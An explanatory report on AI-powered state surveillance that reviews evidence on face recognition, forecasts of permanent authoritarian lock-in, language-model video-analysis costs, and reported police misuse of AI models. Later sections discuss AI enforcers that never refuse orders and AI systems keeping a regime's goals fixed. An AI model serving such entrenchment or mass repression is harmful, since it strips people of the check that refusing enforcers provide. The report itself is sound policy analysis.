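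*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro 2025), an undergraduate thesis, tested whether police face recognition prevents crime by studying eight Massachusetts cities that banned it between 2019 and 2021. If the technology had been preventing crime, crime should have risen in those cities relative to the rest of the state. Of 12 crime measures, only property damage changed significantly, rising by about four incidents a month per 100,000 people. That result was significant only at the 10% level, at which chance alone would produce about one such result in 12. The study could also have missed a large effect, since the margin of error for robbery was about a third of the state's average rate.

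Gao's student thesis on Chicago, where police got face recognition in 2013, found that the technology correlated with less vehicle theft but not with any other crime examined. In Massachusetts, vehicle theft fell by a small, statistically insignificant amount after the bans, whereas Gao's correlation would predict a rise. Neither thesis is strong evidence, and together they give little reason to expect a large effect on theft.

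Police can also have the technology and get little from it. New Orleans police ran their first facial recognition search under a new policy in October 2022, and a year later Politico's *'Wholly ineffective and pretty obviously racist'* found that the searches rarely led to arrests.

Facial recognition's effect on who gets arrested is also disputed. Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and linked the technology to higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people. The 268-city study found no added racial disparity in arrests for violence. It followed cities over time, so it can better separate the technology's effect from other differences between cities, but it does not cover arrests for minor offences.

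### Why dissent can respond differently

A protest is easier to watch than ordinary crime because it happens at a known time and place. Police can put their best cameras on the routes to one square and look for protesters for weeks afterwards. Many protesters also have jobs or university places to lose, so a phone call from the police may be enough to frighten them.

Whether people join a protest also depends on how many others do, which isn't true of most theft. Suppose 10 organisers will turn up whatever happens, 90 people will join if they see at least 10 others, and 900 more will join a crowd of 100. If police stop one organiser on the metro, only 9 people arrive, so the 90 stay away and so do the 900. That one stop has prevented a protest of 1,000 people, whereas stopping one shoplifter prevents only that person's thefts. But if police wait until all 1,000 have gathered, arresting one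 changes almost nothing.

Real crowds are less fragile than the one in this example, and a visible arrest can bring more people out. Still, the example helps explain why a few dozen stops in Moscow might matter, while Iran's police could not end a habit that had already spread to huge numbers of women.

Measurement errors may also make cameras look either less or more effective than they are. Cameras can reveal crimes that nobody would have reported. The College of Policing notes that recorded crime rose in some areas for this reason, which would make cameras look less effective. Censorship of protest news, as in China, makes them look more effective.

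### How selective reporting distorts the picture

Security services have good reason to hide methods that work, such as using a camera match to break up a protest group. The public evidence therefore understates what the systems can do and makes the lags look longer than they are.

Vendors' silence about failures has the opposite effect. Belgrade has no lag in the table because police never got clear authority to use face recognition there, and other cities may have quietly abandoned their systems. Leaving such places out makes the technology look faster and more effective. Buyers may also see a flattering selection of tests. Essex Police (2026) lists two American government test results from July 2022 that the supplier provided when the force was choosing its system. Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police did not conduct “detailed” testing of facial recognition* (2025) criticised the force for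 not doing "formal or detailed" testing of its own.

Police can choose which of their own results to publicise, which pushes estimates upwards. *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (McConvey, 2026) reports that a three-month trial scanned 900,000 faces and led to 79 arrests. That is one arrest for every 11,400 faces, compared with one for about every 3,100 in London. In 6PR's *Police hail deterrence as real success of AI facial recognition trial* (2026), the police commissioner, Col Blanch, said the arrests were only part of the trial's success and pointed to "visible deterrence". Only a comparison with similar places could confirm that claim, as with the Met's claim for Croydon.

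Some police forces also deny using the technology at all. When Boston banned face recognition, the city claimed never to have used it, but Taliaferro cites records showing that its detectives had. If researchers count such a city as having no face recognition, they will underestimate the difference the technology makes. According to *Crime and Video Surveillance*, ordinary cameras pose a related problem because there is often no systematic register of where and when police installed them.

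The choice of location can bias results either way. It makes cameras look more effective in hotspots like Croydon, where crime might have fallen anyway, and makes face recognition look less effective in Chinese cities that bought it after unrest.

In the evidence on crime, the upward biases probably outweigh the downward ones, because the most widely quoted figures come from police and vendors. The true effects are therefore likely smaller than advertised. In the evidence on dissent, the direction of the net bias is harder to judge, because some security services hide what they can do and others exaggerate it.

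## Forecasts of total monitoring and permanent authoritarian rule

Some writers expect AI surveillance to let governments watch everyone all the time, or to make dictatorships permanent. Most of these warnings give no date and apply only if some technology becomes cheap or accurate enough. They therefore cannot be proved wrong by a particular date, but many depend on steps that governments have already tried.

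### What the forecasters wrote

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. He uses "totalitarian" to mean a regime that uses terror to remake human behaviour, as Stalin's and Mao's did. He treats ordinary dictatorships separately and notes that they have always been durable.

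Caplan's estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall over the next 1,000 years, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. Cheap genetic screening for personality changes it much less, to 3% if parents control the screening and 10% if the government regulates it extensively. These figures imply that Caplan saw at most about a one in five chance of a world government, since a fifth of 25% already equals his overall estimate of 5%.

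Caplan thought better surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but was "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", because he believed the real danger to such regimes comes from sceptics inside the ruling party.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that 20th-century dictatorships made bad decisions because they gathered information in one place, where nobody could process it all. Machine learning works better with more data, so AI may turn this weakness into an advantage. He calls the West Bank a working prototype of total surveillance, and imagines North Koreans wearing bracelets that detect anger when they look at a picture of Kim Jong Un. He qualifies most of these claims with "may" or "might", and gives no dates for the ones about surveillance.

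The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) described total monitoring in the most detail. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he asks how a state could stop people from using a newly discovered and very easy way to destroy a city. One answer is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings as they come in, and officers in monitoring stations look into anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. For the 2019 population, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which is slightly more than 1% at market exchange rates and less than 1% only after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries.

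The $140 figure is hypothetical, and Bostrom expected such a system to take "many years" to build. He also warned that the system could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and took no position on whether its benefits would outweigh its dangers.

The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright wrote about existing dictatorships in *The Digital Dictators* (2020), an essay carried by the American think tank CNAS. It opens with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which by 1989 had almost 100,000 employees and at least 500,000 informants in a country of about 16 million. In a passage quoted in Kling's *1984 finally has arrived*, they argue that software can monitor more people with far fewer resources, and that people who assume the state is watching will change their behaviour without physical repression. They don't claim that this will last forever.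 A summary in CNAS's *Digital Dictators* (2020) predicts a "cat-and-mouse dynamic" between citizens and governments.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made the fullest argument for permanence in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Lock-in means that a political order is so secure that no internal force can end it for a very long time. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. With it, they argue, an institution could preserve a precise description of its goals without error and have AI systems pursue them for millions of years. But most of the world's economic and military powers would first have to agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

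The forecast with the nearest date comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic warned that China could greatly expand AI-powered surveillance and repression by 2028 if it keeps closing the gap in computing power, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*.

### Did one step lead to the next?

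Each forecaster expects one development to bring about another without much further effort.

| Forecaster | Step that should follow automatically | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Cheap devices give full coverage | Failed with fixed cameras, worked better with phones; nobody has tried tags on a whole population |
| Harari | A government that collects data can combine it and decide better | Mostly failed |
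| Kendall-Taylor and colleagues | Automated monitoring needs few staff | Failed in Xinjiang |
| Kendall-Taylor and colleagues | People who expect to be identified obey | Failed in Tehran, plausible in Moscow |
| Anthropic | More computing power brings more repression | Too early to tell |
| Finnveden and colleagues | AI systems keep an institution's goals fixed and its power secure | Never tried |
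| Caplan | A regime that controls succession and has no free rivals survives | Never tried |

China's health codes are the best evidence for Bostrom's scenario, because they ran on phones, which people carry with them as they would a wearable tag. But his cost estimate looks too low for a government that also wants to act on what it sees. Xinjiang spent about $350 per resident on security in 2017, two and a half times Bostrom's figure, and officials still couldn't immediately find almost a quarter of the people their platform flagged in one week. The comparison is rough because Xinjiang's budget also paid for police and prisons.

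The cost of a panopticon would depend heavily on how often the software raised an alert. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check an alert. If each tag sets off one alert a month, a full-time officer can cover about 1,800 people. If each tag sets off one a day, the state needs an officer for every 60 people, nearly three times the Stasi's ratio of employees to population.

Harari's argument requires a government that can combine its data, and China's ministry has been telling police forces to share their video since 2012. The data must also be accurate, but Caplan points out that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to pass on bad news. Xinjiang's overworked officials sometimes entered convenient answers in their app, and combining such records doesn't make them more accurate.

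Harari also reports that Israeli forces in the West Bank arrested a Palestinian labourer in 2017 because Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" as "hurt them". They released him when they discovered the error. Mistakes like this waste officers' time, but they may not weaken control much, since anyone who hears about the arrest has a reason to post less.

Xinjiang is also the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that software saves staff. The Stasi had about 600 employees per 100,000 people. Xinjiang had an estimated 478 police per 100,000 in 2017, and the 200,000 cadres who visited homes would add about 800 per 100,000 if they had all worked at once. This comparison overstates Xinjiang's relative staffing because the Stasi figure excludes ordinary police. Software may have saved more labour by replacing informants, of whom East Germany had at least 3,000 per 100,000 people.

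Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright also found that dictatorships have become more durable. According to Democracy Digest, the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and has lasted nearly 25 years since then. They link this to digital tools in general, which help regimes counter mass protest, now the most significant threat to them. AI surveillance can explain very little of the increase, because a regime that was 25 years old in 2020 came to power in about 1995, and face recognition was not good enough for police use until about 2016.

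Anthropic's warning about 2028 is hard to test because China's police could have much more AI monitoring by then just by installing what they have already ordered. They began upgrading their cameras after an order in 2024, and a typical lag from purchase to routine use has been about two years. A better test would be whether police stop more protests before they start, or find people they had no reason to suspect.

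### The argument for lock-in

People who expect permanent dictatorship need four things to be true:

- Monitoring is cheap enough for the regime to find anyone who could organise against it.
- The soldiers, police or machines that enforce its orders are reliable.
- Each new leader wants to preserve the system.
- No foreign country conquers the regime, outcompetes it or shows its people a better way to live.

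Perfect surveillance would secure only part of this. Suppose each kind of threat has a small, constant chance of ending the regime in any given year. Then, approximately:

Average life of the regime in years = 1 / (R + E + S + F)

An authoritarian regime can end through popular revolt, disloyal enforcers, a successor who dismantles the system, or defeat or decline caused by other countries. If the yearly risks of these four add up to 4%, the regime lasts 25 years on average, about as long as the typical recent dictatorship. If revolt makes up half of that risk and surveillance eliminates revolt, the average rises to 50 years. For an average of 1,000 years, the total would have to fall to 0.1%, so the other three risks would have to nearly disappear too.

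Surveillance could also raise some of these risks. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, argues in *Strong Yet Brittle* that digital authoritarianism has strengths but will become a regime's "Achilles' Heel". Zhengzhou provided a small example in 2022, when officials' misuse of health codes turned a dispute about local banks into a national scandal.

#### Cheap monitoring

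The cases provide the most evidence about monitoring, and they support the premise mainly for people the police already know. Moscow police could put known activists on a watchlist and stop them in the metro, but Chinese police could identify the people who marched in November 2022 only afterwards. A regime that wants to last for centuries also has to find opponents before they act.

#### Reliable enforcers

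In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Tokson (2025), a law professor at the University of Utah, makes the best case that AI could remove the risk that soldiers or police will disobey a ruler. Tokson's example is South Korea, where the president declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and politicians barricaded the doors, and the soldiers did not fire. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, the soldier backed down. A machine would not feel shame, and at the extreme, one person who controlled an automated police force could rule without any human supporters.

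No government has tried to rule like that. Tokson describes Chinese police robots that recognise wanted people and follow them only until human officers arrive. Other robots can knock a suspect over or fire a net.

Human enforcers in the autocracies have usually been willing to use violence, as the killings of protesters in Uganda and Iran showed. Robots that obey any order might therefore make more difference in a democracy like South Korea, where soldiers are likely to hesitate before attacking unarmed people. Officials in the autocracies have been less reliable at tedious work, such as the constant checks in Xinjiang.

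#### Succession

Caplan considers succession the main reason that totalitarian rule ended in the Soviet Union and China. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming after Mao's death, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union collapsed. Better street cameras would not have stopped these leaders, because they controlled the police.

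In a summary for Econlib (2005), an economics website, Caplan wrote that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". The chapter's examples are brain scans that expose secret sceptics, genetic selection for obedience, and medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely. AI that never dies or changes its goals would be another example. Face recognition does none of these things, so the cases in this report provide no evidence for or against Caplan's claim.

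#### No outside threat

Caplan argues that free neighbours leave a totalitarian regime with two bad options. If it lets its officials see the outside world, they notice that people elsewhere are richer and happier, and lose faith. If it shuts the world out, it falls behind. It could avoid both only if the free countries disappeared. The problem is much smaller for ordinary dictatorships, Caplan adds, because many of them give their people a reasonable standard of living. Modern China is therefore less vulnerable to comparisons with other countries than it was under Mao.

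The cases don't test this premise, though Iran's experience is suggestive. Caplan mentions George Orwell's idea that foreign enemies help totalitarian regimes keep up ideological fervour. War seems to have had the opposite effect on Iran's headscarf rules, since officials cited it as a reason to avoid trouble at home.

Bostrom and Caplan disagree about how to respond to catastrophic risks. Bostrom thinks that intensive surveillance and effective global governance could together protect civilisation from most dangerous inventions. Caplan had already warned, in a 2008 Econlib post, that people who turn to world government for protection could help bring about something worse. Bostrom accepts that this could happen, and writes that if a bad enough ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress".

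### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a good general reason to distrust forecasts with early dates. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and changing how organisations work, which takes much longer. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production around it.

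Police likewise began using face recognition routinely only years after the software became accurate. A 2018 forecast that China would have total monitoring by 2020 would have been wrong, even though the software was ready and the government had set a deadline.

Slow adoption is less useful for predicting how a surveillance system will be used once it is running. Moscow's police, for example, began using theirs against draft evaders within about a month of the mobilisation order.

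A regime may also need very little surveillance coverage, because it can concentrate on organisers. According to *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, the political scientist Xu Xu found in 2020 that more digital surveillance leads to more targeted repression, which reduces what a dictator has to spend on buying support. If Moscow's 141 known preventive detentions caught the organisers, the thousands of other people the cameras missed would matter little to the regime.

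Soviet history supports this reply but also weakens the case that cameras matter. Caplan writes that after Stalin, the Soviet authorities kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. They did this without face recognition, so a competent police state may gain little from it. A government whose police have trouble finding organisers would gain more, provided there are organisers to find. Women who go out unveiled in Tehran, for example, don't need organisers to do so.

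### Can slow growth still end in lock-in?

Lock-in could still happen, even if forecasts of its date call for caution. Bostrom describes a society that drifts towards total transparency because each new way of collecting data is convenient, until "one more turn of the screw" completes the panopticon. In Britain, police use of AI surveillance spread from one carnival to 14 forces over ten years, and no single step looked like a decision to monitor the country.

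Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, give another reason to worry about slow, disorganised growth. They compared six AI systems, including Xinjiang's platform, Moscow's Sfera and British facial recognition vans. They expected the features that make authoritarian practices possible to vary greatly between political systems, but found them in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. One such feature was human checks that fail because the people using the system don't follow the rules. They also warn that a system can become entrenched when responsibility for it is spread across the many organisations that run its parts. China's disconnected databases may therefore make it harder to hold officials to account as well as to track people.

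Similar features don't necessarily produce similar results. A court forced South Wales Police to suspend its cameras, which no court in Xinjiang could have done.

Governments have also abandoned some surveillance measures and plans. China dropped its health codes in less than three years, Iran stopped texting the owners of cars in which women were unveiled, and Serbia's government twice withdrew bills to authorise face recognition. These decisions ended or prevented particular uses, but people kept their phones and the cameras stayed up, so a later government could quickly allow those uses.

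Bostrom suggests that a state could build a panopticon in advance and leave most of it switched off until an emergency, though he admits that even this might make oppression more likely. Belgrade's cameras are a small, unintended example of such a standby system.

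## Whether language models change the pace

Most of the results so far come from software that compares faces with photographs the police already have. Large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, can do more varied work. Recent versions accept images as well as text, so an officer can type a question about a recording or case files and get an answer. The models could take over some of the watching, reading and typing that earlier systems left to people. If they do, the next systems may go from purchase to routine use in much less than the typical two years.

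### The work they could replace

| Use | Human work it replaces | Step it speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Searching video by description | Watching hours of recordings | Routine use |
| Summarising records about one person | Reading files from several databases | Connection to databases |
| Flagging behaviour without a watchlist | Watching live screens | Routine use |
| Drafting reports | Typing up incidents and cases | Routine use, by freeing officers to respond |

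Video search is the biggest change. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, according to The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report. The new ones let an officer ask for footage of two men handing over a bag, or of a vehicle that has driven past the same spot several times.

A search like this works on footage without a clear view of a face. In Liaobu, that could make the roughly 1,500 police feeds that don't capture faces much more useful without anyone moving a camera. But a search for a woman in a red hat finds every woman wearing one, and police still have to work out which one they want and who she is.

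Once police have a name, the software can compile months of a person's movements and contacts. A co-founder of Airis, a Washington company that sells such a system, told the Financial Times that AI had cut this sort of work "from days to minutes". The claim comes from a vendor, but it is plausible when the records are already in one place. The summary will be only as reliable as those records, so it will repeat the convenient answers that some officials in Xinjiang typed in.

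Prosecutors in Anhui province reportedly review cases of common offences, such as theft and dangerous driving, 50% to 70% faster with an AI system. This is the one figure on how much AI speeds up paperwork, and it comes from *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that relies heavily on Chinese official sources.

### What it would cost to watch every camera

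Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a small unit of text or part of an image. The cost of having a model look at a camera's pictures all year is:

Yearly cost per camera = frames per day × tokens per frame × 365 × price per token

One frame every ten seconds is 8,640 frames a day. At 300 tokens per frame and $0.10 per million tokens, processing one camera's frames costs about $95 a year. For 200 million cameras, roughly CSET's 2021 estimate for China, the total is about $19 billion a year.

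The podcast host Dwarkesh made a similar calculation for 100 million American cameras in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* and got $30 billion, mainly because he assumed 1,000 tokens per frame. The lower figure seems reasonable, since one of Google's products counts an image as 258 tokens.

Actual prices vary a lot. The Google prices below come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, and the Alibaba price from CloudPrice's *Qwen3 VL Flash*.

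| Model | Price per million input tokens | One camera for a year | 200 million cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen3-VL-Flash | $0.05 | $47 | $9.5 billion |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in batches | $0.125 | $118 | $24 billion |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $237 | $47 billion |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $1,419 | $284 billion |

Alibaba's price is the most relevant to China, where the company offers the model from Beijing. But the table covers only input costs. If the model also wrote a 20-token note about each frame, the total would rise to $14.5 billion at Alibaba's output price of $0.40 per million tokens.

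China spent about Rmb1.2 trillion (roughly $180 billion) on domestic security in 2017, so this annual cost would be about 8% of that budget. China could afford it, but the sum is not trivial. Three years of spending at that rate would roughly equal what analysts think China spent on its first generation of surveillance hardware.

Paying people to watch the cameras would cost far more. If a viewer costs Rmb60,000 a year (about $8,800) and can watch 20 cameras, watching 200 million cameras around the clock would take about 42 million people working 40-hour weeks. They would cost $370 billion a year, or 25 times the Alibaba bill.

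No government employs that many viewers, though. At Urumqi's ratio of about 160 cameras per employee, China would need about 1.25 million viewers. They would cost $11 billion, not much less than the software. The software therefore wouldn't save much on wages, but it would analyze pictures that nobody looks at now.

The calculation leaves out networks, storage, electricity, repairs and the officers who respond. It also assumes that one frame every ten seconds is enough, although a thief can snatch a phone in two seconds. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, estimates that analysing streamed video costs about 10 cents an hour. At that rate, analysing video around the clock would cost about $876 per camera per year, or $175 billion for all 200 million cameras.

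A simple motion detector could also cut the cost by discarding frames in which nothing moves. If one frame in ten remained, the bill would fall by 90%. Hikvision's newer cameras do much of the analysis on their own chips, so police pay for the hardware once instead of for every frame.

Dwarkesh expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold each year, which would bring the American total down to $300 million within two years. Prices don't always fall from one model to the next. Google charges $0.30 per million tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, slightly more than for the older 3.1 version. This doesn't refute the forecast, which is about the price of a given level of ability, because the newer model may be better. Even if image analysis were free, the other costs would remain.

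### False alarms

How useful behaviour alerts are depends mostly on how often the software raises false alarms. Liaobu's 2,070 feeds, sampled at one frame every ten seconds, would produce about 18 million frames a day. If the software wrongly flagged one frame in 100,000, staff would get about 180 false alarms a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take 15 hours, which two people could manage. If it wrongly flagged one frame in 1,000, the town would need about 190 people a day to check the alarms.

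No published independent test seems to show which of these is closer to the truth for the products Chinese police are buying. The tenders and industry executives in Olcott's investigation give no error rates. Ryan and colleagues report that Panyu Prison in Guangzhou uses a roll-call system that flags prisoners who look angry, prompting a psychologist to intervene, but they don't report how often the flagged prisoners were actually angry.

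Behaviour recognition is also harder to test than face recognition. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, but people can disagree about whether someone is loitering. A man standing by a bridge for ten minutes may be suicidal or waiting for a friend.

### Proposals

Much of the evidence people cite for AI policing comes from sales pitches. *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* (Wang, 2025) describes a Beijing conference where companies and government researchers addressed police officers from across the country. A researcher from the Ministry of Public Security said that robots could patrol the streets and look for protest banners. One chief executive suggested that software could infer a person's state of mind from sources such as medical history, online shopping and smart home appliances. Wang found it hard to tell how many of the products worked.

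AI companies have found similar plans among their own users. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a banned user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would have compared transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by people the police considered dangerous. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone built it. Golden Shield already used bookings to find blacklisted travellers in the 2000s.

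Other banned users got closer to a product. Those described in OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) wrote sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool and debugged its code. The tool itself ran on other companies' models.

### Purchases

Contracts are better evidence, though they don't always show what kind of AI the police bought. SDIC Intelligence, a state-owned company, won a contract worth about $2 million from a county in south-western China for a platform to analyse where people go and when. It won another of similar value in Dongguan, the city that includes Liaobu, to build profiles of phone users from their movements, deliveries and contacts. Wang thinks some of this technology is probably already in use, but neither description mentions a language model.

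In 2023 the town of Zhangjiang, in Shanghai's Pudong district, sought a platform to analyse about 2,300 video sources and raise an alarm when crowds gathered. Baidu, a large Chinese AI company, won the contract. The tender also called for the system to "intelligently enforce the law" against illegal parking, street vendors and people who dry bicycles on the street. Ryan and colleagues couldn't establish what that meant in practice, though it might mean issuing fines without an officer.

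### Use

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 language model in January 2025 for anyone to download. By February, Hangzhou had announced that its "City Brain", a platform that combines data from across the city, was using the model. The same month, police in Weiyuan county, in Gansu province, said their own DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. Many other police bureaus made similar announcements that year.

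A month is very fast, but announcing a model takes much less work than changing how officers do their jobs. Ryan and colleagues warn that some of the capabilities they describe may be marketing or propaganda, and they consider generative AI in city surveillance to be at an early stage. Cheung and Lau (2025) found in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that most police uses were still pilots and that officers mainly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. They cite a 2024 book by Minxin Pei for this, but it came out before R1, so it can support their point that local policing is very labour-intensive but not their claim about how police use DeepSeek.

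The most detailed account from inside a police operation concerns propaganda and harassment. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a banned user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish internal status reports. According to these reports, 300 people in one province worked on online influence operations, and teams there had experimented with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models. Other reports described using AI to monitor and profile targets. OpenAI competes with both developers and couldn't verify the claims about their models, but it found online activity that closely matched some of the operations.

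The results look poor for so many staff. AI made posts easier to write but didn't get people to read them. The user's unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments.

The clearest case of AI video analysis in use is Israel's, against a foreign government. Before the war with Iran began in February 2026, Israeli intelligence had collected huge amounts of footage from Tehran's traffic cameras. AI tools helped its officers find patterns in the movements of senior officials' bodyguards. Those patterns helped Israel locate the meeting where it killed Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader. Human sources and other intelligence also contributed, so it is impossible to say how much depended on the video.

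Israel had less success in Gaza. It used software that recognises people by their walk to look for Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, but killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter. The drone that filmed him just before he died did not identify him, because he was wearing goggles and a scarf. Video analysis has improved since then, but it still cannot find someone who stays away from cameras.

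The Irish Times reports that at least one European government, which it does not name, also uses such tools in its cities. An official from that country called searching for behaviour "the holy grail of surveillance". The article mentions no arrests or other results.

### Will the next lags be shorter?

The best reason to expect shorter lags is that many police forces have already done the slow work of installing cameras. To upgrade, they can keep the cameras and replace the servers that process the video, as some in China are doing, and download a capable model for free. Officers need little training to type a request.

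The Chinese government also wants this to happen. Its guidelines, translated by CSET, tell officials to deploy large models "in an orderly fashion" and to aim for "real impact".

But China's current upgrade has not been especially fast. Two years after the minister's order, about the typical lag for face recognition, the first installations were still concentrated in crowded districts. The order may have come before the best products were ready, so the next upgrade could be quicker.

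Getting access to data will probably remain a bigger problem than analysing it. Pudong's City Brain had at least 290,000 connected cameras by 2021, according to Western press reports cited by Ryan and colleagues. A Shanghai news outlet had reported in 2019 that the system shared over 8,000 video channels with the police. The figures are two years apart, but the police evidently could not see most of the footage. Language models can interpret records in different formats, which should make databases easier to combine, but other departments would still have to hand over their data.

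Police also have to act on what the software finds. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Better software could hardly have made that arrest much faster. In Uganda, a quicker alert would help only if police had a working camera and an officer to send.

Language models have also given governments a new reason to be careful, because a camera network that police can search easily is just as useful to a foreign spy who breaks into it. Iran installed extra cameras to watch the crowds during the December 2025 protests. Israel hacked them and learned about the membership of the Basij, the paramilitary force Iran uses for internal security. After Khamenei's death, Russia switched off parts of the system that protects Vladimir Putin while engineers tried to isolate it from the internet. If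 other governments respond by keeping their networks separate, they will lose some of the benefit of connecting them.

The lag will probably shrink most for investigations. A police force with working cameras and access to the footage could start searching it by description within months. Detectives would benefit at once because they already know which crime they are investigating. Preventing crimes or protests should take longer, because it requires accurate alerts, spare officers and leaders who want them to intervene.

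Fear could arrive sooner than either. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that surveillance "doesn't need to achieve a very high accuracy" to influence people who believe they are being watched. That may be true of a new system whose limits nobody knows, but women in Tehran had time to learn that the authorities rarely punished what they could see.

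### Could AI replace the enforcers?

A regime that wanted to last forever would need enforcers who never disobey. Dwarkesh points out that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 after East German border guards refused to shoot people trying to leave. He expects nearly all soldiers and police to be AI systems within 20 years, and worries that if those systems are obedient, governments will no longer be checked by soldiers and police who might refuse orders.

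AI has gone furthest in replacing people who enforce rules online, where nobody has to be arrested. Ryan and colleagues find that AI now does much of the censorship in China and can delete a banned post within seconds. Their review of more than 100 job advertisements for censors shows that companies still need people to make political and cultural judgements. There is much less evidence that AI is replacing police on the street. Police in the city of Jiujiang had deployed more than 560 drones by 2024, but surveillance drones don't replace the officers who detain people.

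AI can also make human officials more obedient. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who declines to charge someone the AI system recommends prosecuting must explain why and get a superior's approval. Leniency therefore takes more paperwork and leaves a record. The effect on verdicts may be small, since Chinese courts already convict 99.7% of defendants.

An AI system could in principle refuse an order, as the border guards did, and some companies have tried to build in limits. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dwarkesh admires the refusal but doubts it would stop a determined government, which could soon use a freely available model instead.

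In October 2025 a Chinese law enforcement user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later the user came back with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without the model's help.
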